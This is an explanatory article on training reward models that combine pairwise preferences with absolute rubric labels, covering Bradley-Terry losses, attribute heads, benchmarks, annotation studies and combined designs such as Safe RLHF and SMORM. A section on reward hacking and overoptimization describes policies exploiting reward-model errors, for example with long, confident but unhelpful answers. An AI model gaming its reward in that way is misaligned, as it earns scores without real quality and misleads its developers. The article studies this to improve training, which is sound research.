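# Combining pairwise preferences with absolute rubric labels in reward model training

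## Reward models, comparisons and absolute labels

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer for a given prompt. Developers use the scores to train a language model towards better answers or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Most of what people want from an answer, such as tact in a condolence letter, is hard to capture in a formula, so developers collect people's judgements of answers and fit the reward model to them. Training a language model with a reward model built this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

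Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, for which an annotator, human or machine, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some reward models also learn from absolute labels, for which the annotator rates a single answer on its own, such as a 3 out of 4 for correctness or a "no" for whether it cites a source. A combined model learns from both. The reason to build one is that a reward model can't learn some things from comparisons alone.

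### From an answer to a score, and from a score to a better policy

The usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out with code, starts from an existing language model. The network reads the prompt and the answer together and turns them into a long list of numbers, the feature vector, taken at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This part is the backbone. On top of it sits the head, a small layer that turns the feature vector into a score. For a linear head with weights w and a constant b, the score of answer y to prompt x is

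r(x, y) = w · f(x, y) + b

where f is the backbone. Nearly all the parameters are in f. A second or third head therefore costs almost nothing to add, which is much of the practical appeal of putting comparisons and absolute labels into one network.

The language model on the receiving end of the scores is the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score; the policy itself does not change. Policy gradient training does change it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process can drift into repetition or gibberish that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

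maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and λ sets how much that movement costs.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn r from comparisons, one needs a rule that links scores to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard one in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A network's output can be any number, including a negative one, so one sets p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

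P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of those probabilities, so the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

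If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70.

The two scores enter the loss only through their difference. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
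| Original scores | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Plus 10 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Minus 10 | −8.0 | −9.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers, the first a little clearer, and another has two wrong answers, the first a little less wrong. The annotator gives both pairs the same label, and scores of 2.0 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second fit both pairs equally well. The data don't identify zero, or any other score, as the line between an acceptable answer and a bad one. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its scores are not wholly arbitrary across prompts, but the labels provide no check on how they compare. The head's constant b also cancels when two scores are subtracted, so comparisons never train it.

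Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-n still picks the same answer, and in policy training the average reward of every possible policy shifts by the same amount. The constant matters when scores are compared across prompts. Lambert gives an example of rejection sampling, in which a developer fine-tunes the policy on its own highest-scoring answers. There are five prompts with four answers each, and taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.7 to every score for the fifth prompt would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but put all four of that prompt's answers in the top five. A fixed cut-off, such as discarding every answer that scores below 1, has the same weakness.

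### Three kinds of attribute head

Absolute labels provide the fixed reference point that pairwise comparisons lack. A correctness rating of 1 out of 4 means the answer is poor, whatever the alternative. The head that learns these ratings is called an attribute head, and its form depends on the type of label.

A regression head learns to output a number that matches the annotator's rating. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) uses the common loss, the squared distance between the predicted ratings and the annotators' ratings, summed over attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. If the head outputs 3.4 where the annotator gave 3, the loss is 0.16. Adding 10 to every output would raise that loss to 108.16 but would not change a loss computed from comparisons.

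The weakness of regression is that it predicts an average rating, and annotators' ratings do not always cluster around their average. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of the answers had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. If half the annotators rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, a well-trained regression head gives it a 2, even though no one rated it 2. Their reward head instead predicts a whole distribution of ratings, while earlier designs predict a bell curve or a fixed set of quantiles.

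Yes/no classification suits labels such as "the final answer is correct" or "the reply states a dosage". The sigmoid converts the head's output to a probability p, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. An output of zero now means even odds. Lambert describes outcome reward models of this type, which learn from solutions that a checker has marked right or wrong and do not need a second solution to the same problem.

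Ordinal classification is for labels that have an order but no agreed distance between them. Process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning, typically use "incorrect", "neutral" and "correct". The version in Lambert's book has one output per class and an ordinary classification loss, which ignores the order, so it penalises mistaking an incorrect step for a correct one no more than mistaking it for a neutral one. An ordinal head instead keeps a single score s and learns a cut-off c between each pair of neighbouring levels. The probability of a label above a cut-off is σ(s − c). With cut-offs at −1 and 1, a score of 0.5 gives an 18% chance of "incorrect", 44% of "neutral" and 38% of "correct". Because every prompt shares the same cut-offs, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores would change its predicted label probabilities.

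Absolute labels also carry information about ranking, since any two ratings can be subtracted. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model on ratings and another on comparisons. The ratings version averaged 66.2 on standard tests of ranking, and the comparisons version averaged 65.8. The datasets differed in size and content, so this is rough evidence, but it suggests that the two kinds of label overlap a good deal and that the main thing ratings add is the anchor.

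### Reward hacking

However it is trained, a reward model is an approximation, and optimising against it tends to expose its errors. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's score rises under the reward used in training while its quality by a better measure stalls or falls. Lambert gives the example of long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are unhelpful. He also distinguishes reward hacking, where the reward is the wrong target, from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

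Observing this is expensive if people have to re-judge the answers at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continues, the proxy score, given by the smaller model, keeps rising, while the gold score, given by the larger model that isn't used in the optimisation, rises at first, then peaks and falls.

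For best-of-n, they found that the formula d(α − βd) fits the gold curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. They calculated that simple random noise in the proxy would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. The fall therefore suggests another cause, such as a systematic error that the policy exploits.

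Lambert expects future RLHF to combine pairwise data with additional loss functions as one way to address this. He warns that a more specific reward function can make training less stable and easier to exploit.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually compare reward models on fixed sets of answers. *RewardBench* (2024), run by the research institute Ai2, is a collection of prompts in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A model gets a prompt right when it scores the chosen answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, with 1,865 mostly unseen prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, and a good model must score all of these above every wrong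 one without favouring some right answers over others. *RM-Bench* (Yantao Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors when style favours the wrong answer. Its hard split pairs a plain correct answer with a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one.

In late 2026, the best systems still have some room to improve on RewardBench 2 and less on RM-Bench. The top entry in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* (2026), a June paper on a judge with written evaluation instructions, lists the same model at 92.8 on RM-Bench and its own best system at 85.0 on RewardBench 2 and 91.5 on RM-Bench. A model trained on ordinary comparison data can still score much lower. A September paper, *Patterning in Practice* (2026), trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a popular preference dataset and got 87.6 on the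 easy split of RM-Bench and 42.4 on the hard split, where random guessing would average 50.

All three benchmarks compare scores within a prompt. Adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt, however large, would not change its results on any of them. They therefore cannot measure whether scores are comparable across prompts, which is what absolute labels most clearly add.

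A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still hold up poorly under optimisation. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top models of the time, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models. But when they trained policies with 17 of them, all the decent reward models led to about equally good policies, and some high scorers failed badly because they and the policy had been trained from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. *HARVE* (2026) tested exploitability directly by running eight open reward models on pairs of good and hacked answers. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases, but for one type of attack, one model did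 so in only 21%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large gold evaluator on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak in the gold evaluator's ratings. In one of these seven settings, the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by step 460, while the immediate judge's policy peaked at 961. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, but choosing a judge by its test-set accuracy would still usually have meant choosing the worse one for training.

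### Three questions about adding absolute labels

Absolute labels may reduce reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy has fewer shortcuts when it must do well on correctness and brevity as well as general quality. But a poorly fitted attribute head gives the policy another flawed score to exploit.

Absolute rubric labels may make the reward easier to interpret. When a response gets a low correctness score but a high overall score, a developer can see where to look for a problem, unless the overall score doesn't depend on anything the correctness head measures.

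Comparisons and absolute labels could pull the model in conflicting directions, since training on one kind of judgement can help or harm another. When Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on mathematics alone in *RM-OPD*, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.8% to 91.6% on code but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety.

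## Choosing which labels to collect

Developers who want to train a reward model on both preferences and rubric labels first have to decide what to ask annotators. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer gives a working method in two lines, and another gives the same method after three paragraphs on the chemistry of hard water. An annotator comparing them may mark the first "slightly better". That judgement can reflect anything the annotator noticed, including qualities missing from the rubric. But the label doesn't include the reason, and the annotator could have chosen the same label if the method didn't work.

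Rating each attribute separately captures some of the information that a pairwise preference leaves out. If two answers both score 4 for correctness but score 1 and 3 for verbosity, the ratings indicate that both methods work and that the answers differ in length. Ratings miss differences smaller than one step of the scale and qualities that no attribute covers. They also reflect the annotator's habits, since one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. A comparison cancels out habits that affect both answers equally. Yes/no labels on rubric criteria, such as "tells the reader to rinse the kettle", record specific things an answer did, but they leave out matters of degree and everything outside the rubric.

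In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off directly by asking 15 experts, five for each of three categories, to rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when their rankings came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The ratings helped fix the scale. Two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.282 points on average, and by 0.157 once both used some consistently rated paintings as reference points.

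### HelpSteer2-Preference

The best-known matched data for language model answers come from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in writing. The researchers left zero off the scale so that annotators had to prefer one answer, unless they declared both invalid. Three to five people labeled most pairs.

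The annotators agreed only moderately, with a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They averaged the three labels and dropped another 22% of pairs because the average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. The two filters removed roughly 30% of the pairs and left 7,118, of which 6,766 were for training.

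Much of that rise comes from the selection itself, because keeping the closest labels and discarding the pairs people disagree about is bound to raise agreement. The 0.878 figure measures agreement among the labels that were kept, so 0.489 better predicts how far two annotators will agree on a new pair. The filtering also removes many close calls, which tilts the training set towards easy pairs.

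The two kinds of label overlap heavily. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a rating difference of 3 or 4. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, though, 45.5% still had a consistent preference, while 7.4% of all pairs had different ratings but no overall preference. Together with the share of pairs rated equal, about 27%, these figures imply the following breakdown before the researchers dropped the zeros:

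| | Equal helpfulness ratings | Different helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison favours one answer | 12% | 66% |
| No overall preference | 15% | 7% |

Comparisons separate about one pair in eight that the helpfulness ratings leave tied. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons are finer-grained, which is plausible, but the procedure would produce some of these separations from noise alone. If annotators saw no difference and tossed a coin to decide which response was "slightly better", three of them would all agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and the processing would keep three matching labels.

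The 0.90 correlation probably also overstates how closely the ratings match preferences. The same person gave both kinds of label in one sitting, with both answers in view, and someone who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. Averaging over several people also raises the correlation by reducing noise.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

The two kinds of label match much less well when they are collected separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gathered ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons of the same answers that allowed "equal". They turned each pair of ratings into a comparison and checked it against the direct one. The two disagreed for about 60% of pairs, for both people (500 pairs) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs).

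That headline figure needs unpacking, because it counts a tie against a slight preference as a disagreement. For the human labels, the breakdown was:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both are ties | 13.3% |
| One is a tie, the other is not | 45.0% |
| They favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Outright reversals therefore occur in about one pair in seven. Most disagreements between people also involve ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while another picked a winner.

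Even the reversals may be due more to annotators' ordinary inconsistency than to the type of label. When both of Bansal's labels favored one answer over the other, they favored the same answer 66% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to repeat their own comparisons in a second session, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The near match could be luck, since this sample had only 75 comparisons and came from a different task, judging answers that draw on a user's history. The result does show that ratings can't be expected to match comparisons that annotators would not themselves repeat.

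There is some evidence that people attend to different things when they compare answers than when they rate them. In one of Bansal's examples, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down for straying from the instructions. The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over the starting policy by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model 5.0. Evaluating with only one type of label can therefore favour the reward model trained on that type.

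Disagreement can also reflect taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, as well as graded comparisons of answers, and found wide disagreement in both. The ratings cover only 50 prompts, so they are more useful for studying how opinion varies than for training.

### Can one kind of label replace the other?

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that criterion labels contain more information than pairwise preferences. Their PointRubric dataset gives each prompt six criteria, two hard requirements with a weight of 3 and four softer ones with a weight of 1, and labels every answer on each. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all six. Comparing two answers' scores gives a preference, if both were labeled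 on the same rubric. Criterion labels can't be recovered from preferences, because "A is better" does not identify which criteria A met.

This is logically sound, but it recovers the preference implied by the rubric's scores. Suppose answer A meets both hard criteria and none of the soft ones, while B meets one hard criterion and all four soft ones. A scores 6 out of 10 and B scores 7, so B wins. If the hard criteria were each weighted 5 instead of 3, A would score 10 out of 14 and B would score 9, so A would win. A person comparing the answers might prefer either one, or decide based on something the rubric leaves out.

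Two human checks in the same work gave encouraging but limited evidence. In the first, one annotator relabelled the criteria for 50 pairs, and the resulting preferences matched those derived from GPT-4o's labels on 96% of the pairs. This tests whether GPT-4o applies the rubric properly, but it can't show that the rubric captures what people want, because the annotator and GPT-4o used the same rubric and weights. In the second check, people directly compared a trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. Excluding ties and unsure cases, their preferences agreed with the rubric scores on 69 of 72 pairs. The trained policy scored much higher on GPT-4o's rubric labels, so many of these comparisons were probably easy. The annotators in both checks were members of the research team.

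In contrast, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA got "comparatively lackluster" results in early experiments when they trained Bradley-Terry models on comparisons derived from ratings. They attribute this to people having different expectations when they rate answers one by one than when they rank them, so two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. They report the result only in passing, and a measured comparison would be stronger evidence.

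Older experiments outside language modelling also suggest that people compare items more accurately than they score them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), 100 online workers per task either gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or said which of two items had the larger number. Comparisons derived from the numbers had more errors than direct comparisons in all seven tasks: 46% against 17% for distances, for example, and 18% against 6% for the areas of circles. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The gap was smallest, 31% against 29%, for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a model's answers.

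The two claims are compatible. Criterion labels can replace comparisons when the rubric is nearly complete and its items are easy to check, as with a list of required facts. A general helpfulness rating on a five-point scale is a weaker substitute, particularly when the answers are similar in quality.

### Fitting ratings or fitting their differences

A developer who has only ratings still has a choice of loss. The reward model can learn to predict each rating (a pointwise loss) or the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise loss). NVIDIA's finding concerns where comparisons come from, whereas Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, hold the ratings fixed and ask which loss makes better use of them. They assume that the average rating of answer a to prompt x has two parts:

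r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

The reward model is able to represent f. The term b depends only on the prompt, as when annotators mark hard questions more harshly, and the model may have no way to represent it. Lee and colleagues call it a nuisance, because it has no bearing on which answer to a prompt is best. With g as the model's prediction, the two losses are averages of

pointwise: (g(x, a) − r(x, a))²

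pairwise: ((g(x, a) − g(x, a′)) − (r(x, a) − r(x, a′)))²

Since b(x) is part of both ratings in the pairwise loss, it disappears when one subtracts them.

For example, suppose the model sees only how many sources an answer cites, so its score is w × sources + c. Each extra source makes an answer one point better, but annotators score every answer to the second prompt three points lower.

| Prompt | Sources cited | Rating | Pointwise prediction |
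|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| First | 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |

The best pointwise fit has w = −0.2 and c = 2.3, so the model penalizes citing sources and picks the wrong answer to both prompts. Its total squared error is 1.8, whereas the correct weight, w = 1, would give an error of 9 even with the best constant. The pairwise loss compares answers only within each prompt, where one more source always goes with one more point, so minimizing it gives w = 1 with no error.

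If the prompt indicated that the marking would be strict, the model could learn the three-point shift, and the pointwise fit would also give w = 1. The pointwise fit is distorted when the model can't represent the shift. Lee and colleagues' bound on the pointwise error includes a term for this misfit that more data will not shrink, while the pairwise bound has no such term.

Subtraction also increases variance. Suppose there is no shift, but both answers to the first prompt cite one source and both answers to the second cite three, with ratings of 3, 3, 5 and 5. Training with the pointwise loss easily recovers w = 1. The differences within each prompt are all zero, so they contain no information about w. In practice, a few pairs will differ in the relevant quality, and the estimate will depend on those pairs, each with the noise of two ratings. One factor in the pairwise bound can grow without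 limit as such pairs become rarer.

Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 200 prompts and eight answers each, show both effects. They measured regret, the reward lost by taking the answer the model scored highest instead of the best one. When only 2% of sampled answers came from the rarer of two groups that differed in true value, regret was 0.004 lower with the pointwise loss if prompts did not shift. With the pairwise loss, it was 0.019 lower under a moderate shift and 0.249 lower under the largest.

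They also trained linear scorers on a frozen language model's features, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models rather than from people. Once each prompt had at least 64 rated answers, the pairwise loss had lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 answers per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%. Few projects have even 64 ratings per prompt. Pairwise training also did better in a test of guiding search on mathematics problems, but by only one to three problems out of 100.

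All of these tests involve picking the best answer to a given prompt, and b(x) is useless for that. But in a combined model, b(x) may include the overall level of quality that the absolute labels are meant to supply. A developer with several rated answers per prompt can fit the differences between ratings to learn the ranking, and the ratings themselves to learn the level.

### Who writes the labels, and what they cost

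Language models generate many of the labels now in use. Lee and colleagues note that the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, began as numerical ratings from GPT-4.

Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents per label. Comparisons cost twice as much because the researchers requested each one in both orders, recording a tie if the results differed. The number of labels matters more than the unit price. Rating their five answers to a prompt takes five labels and costs about 3 cents, while comparing every pair takes ten labels and costs about 13 cents. Criterion labels can be even cheaper. Xie and colleagues paid GPT-4o prices of about $2.43 for 3,766 of them, or about 0.06 cents each.

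Comparisons are more attractive when people do the labelling, because people compare items faster than they score them. Shah and colleagues' workers finished the comparison version sooner in every task, for example in 84 seconds against 305 for city distances. The comparison version may also have required fewer answers, so the time saved per judgement is probably smaller. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) later proved that the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of label, up to a constant factor. Which kind gives the better ranking therefore depends mainly on the noise in each label, however many a project collects. In 2014, Shah and colleagues advised measuring that noise on a few items with known answers before choosing which kind to collect.

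Labels from a model can be about as accurate as those from one additional person. In Bansal's data, a held-out human matched the majority comparison 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 60.5% of the time. GPT-4o's criterion labels matched a human's on 90.9% of decisions, weighted by importance, with most of the disagreement on soft criteria such as clarity and completeness. But GPT-3.5's ratings left 57.4% of pairs tied, compared with 40.8% for human ratings.

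A less visible risk is that the reward model learns the labelling model's preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of RewardBench's hard chat category where people had decided which answer was right, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided. Human labels don't guarantee quality either. The same researchers cite earlier work in which a base model scored no more than 60% on that category when trained on any of three older preference datasets, including one from human annotators at Anthropic, but above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2's ratings.

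### A rule for choosing

The choice of labels should depend first on how the developer will use the scores. If the reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, human comparisons are the better choice, and annotators should record how strong each preference is, for example "slightly" or "much" better. The developer needs absolute labels if scores have to meet a fixed threshold, be comparable across prompts or show where an answer failed. Yes/no criteria suit requirements that a reader can check, and a model can label most of those cheaply. For matters of taste, it is better to have people compare answers.

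A developer considering a combined model can run a pilot on a few hundred pairs to decide whether to collect both kinds of label. One group of annotators compares each pair twice, some days apart and with ties allowed, and another group rates each answer alone. If the order implied by the ratings matches the comparisons about as often as the two rounds of comparisons match each other, ratings are enough, and the developer can derive pairwise preferences from them. If it matches much less often, the comparisons contain information that the ratings don't, and the developer should collect both kinds of label on the same answers. If close pairs are filtered out of the comparison data, their ratings should still be kept, because they show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

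## Training both heads with one loss

After collecting the labels, the developer has to write a loss that uses both kinds. The easiest way to avoid this is to train two models and combine only their scores. DeepMind mostly did this for Sparrow, a question-answering agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). For the training data, raters picked the best of several possible replies. In other conversations, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as one against giving financial advice, and then recorded whether it had.

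One of Sparrow's reward models was trained on preferences. Another took a conversation and a rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. Both started from the same language model and shared its lower 64 layers, which stayed frozen. Each had its own trainable copy of the top 16 layers, so training on rules could not affect the preference model.

The preference model also used some absolute labels, through two extra losses. One trained it to predict whether an answer with a cited source was plausible and supported by that source. The other used a flag that raters could set when every reply they saw was poor. Training then pushed the scores of all those replies below zero. The flag takes raters little effort and provides the fixed reference point that comparisons lack. Glaese and colleagues found that the two losses improved the preference model. In 2023, Meta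 similarly added a safety classification loss to the comparison loss of the safety reward model for Llama 2, its family of open language models.

### One score for both kinds of label

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, took the idea further and trained a single output on comparisons and absolute labels in equal measure. Their annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then said which of two answers was more harmful. The cost model turns an answer into one number, C, which is higher for more harmful answers. If H is the more harmful answer in a pair, L is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

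loss = −log σ(C(H) − C(L)) − log σ(s(H) × C(H)) − log σ(s(L) × C(L))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are binary cross-entropy losses on the safety labels, which train the model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues point out that these label terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons, against an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which scores 0. All three terms are therefore in the same units, and none can have a much stronger effect on a score than the others.

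Suppose both answers are safe, with C(H) = −0.5 and C(L) = −2.0. The comparison term has a loss of 0.20 and pushes C(H) up with a gradient of 0.18, which widens the gap between the two scores. The label term for H has a loss of 0.47 and pushes C(H) down with a gradient of 0.38, which moves it further from the boundary. C(H) falls because the label term's gradient is larger.

Over three rounds of data collection, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of held-out pairs as the annotators had and classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly. To test the design, Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as its cost signal, and harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. This is decent evidence that comparisons add something to the safety labels, perhaps because they give the policy a direction to improve in even among answers that are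 all unsafe. The ablation doesn't show whether safety labels make the ranking better or worse. Testing this would require a cost model trained on comparisons alone and evaluated on the same pairs.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the design has a structural flaw, because comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. In their example, one answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9, and a second is also labelled safe but is always judged the more harmful of the two. With this two-to-one ratio of comparisons to labels, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

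The arithmetic is right for the loss as written, but *Safe RLHF* uses a slightly different loss. It adds a label term for both answers every time a pair comes up, so an answer that appears in four pairs gets four label terms. With equal counts, the best-fitting cost in the example is −0.45, halfway between the other answer and the boundary, and the answer stays safe. The example also treats all ten pairs as copies of one comparison, although five answers would form ten different pairs.

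The underlying worry is still sound. In this example, the safe answer is scored as unsafe once the comparisons have more than about 1.7 times the weight of the labels. A developer can reach that ratio by accident by feeding in each label once per answer and each comparison once per pair. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also read images, adds a coefficient that scales the label terms, so the developer can at least choose the balance deliberately.

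Pandit and colleagues instead drop the comparisons and train a plain classifier. Human evaluators preferred their policy's answers about 60% of the time. But they also changed the training data and how policy training penalises harm, so this result can't show whether the cost model should be trained on comparisons. The classifier ablation in *Safe RLHF* suggests that it should.

### Two heads on one backbone

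A single score makes sense when both labels measure the same thing, as "more harmful" and "unsafe" do. But a correct answer can still lose to a clearer one, so a model that used one number for both correctness and overall preference would have to compromise between them. Separate heads avoid this compromise while both kinds of label still train the same features.

This is the design of SMORM, the joint single- and multi-objective reward model of Zhang and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The overall head computes its score as w · f, where f is the backbone's feature vector. The attribute heads multiply the same f by their own weights, v₁, v₂ and so on, to predict ratings. The loss is a plain sum:

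loss = −log σ(w · f(preferred) − w · f(rejected)) + Σ (vₖ · f(rated answer) − ratingₖ)²

Training averages the left-hand term over the comparison dataset and the right-hand term over the dataset of rated answers. The overall head receives gradients only from comparisons, and the attribute heads only from ratings. The backbone receives the sum of both, so joint training can help or harm only through its effect on the backbone.

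The formula does not require the rated answers to come from the compared pairs, which is convenient because few projects have both kinds of label on the same answers. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues combined 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise preferences, with the 20,000 human-rated answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In another, they combined 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback with the 240,000 GPT-rated answers in UltraFeedback. Using separate datasets also means that some of the gain from joint training may come from training on more answers.

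A trained SMORM offers three possible rewards from one pass through the backbone. SMORM-F is the overall head's score, SMORM-L is the mean of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the outputs of both heads. SMORM-M can be skewed because comparisons do not fix the scale of the overall score. If overall scores run from −10 to 10 and ratings from 0 to 4, the average mostly reflects the overall score. A plain mean of HelpSteer2's attributes is also flawed because it treats verbosity as a merit.

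### What one training step does

The terms in the sum can push on the model with very different force, even though the sum looks balanced as written. The table shows one example for each type of head. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the head's output, so it measures how hard the example pushes on that output.

| Head | Output | Label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
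| Overall, Bradley-Terry | 1.2 and 0.7 | First answer preferred | 0.474 | 0.378 on each score |
| Correctness, regression | 3.1 | 4 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Yes/no criterion | Probability 0.6 | Yes | 0.511 | 0.4 on the logit |

The Bradley-Terry gradient is one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, here 1 − σ(0.5). It pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down by the same amount. The squared-error gradient is twice the error, here 2 × 0.9. The yes/no head's gradient is the gap between the label and the predicted probability, here 1 − 0.6, and it acts on the logit, the head's output before the sigmoid.

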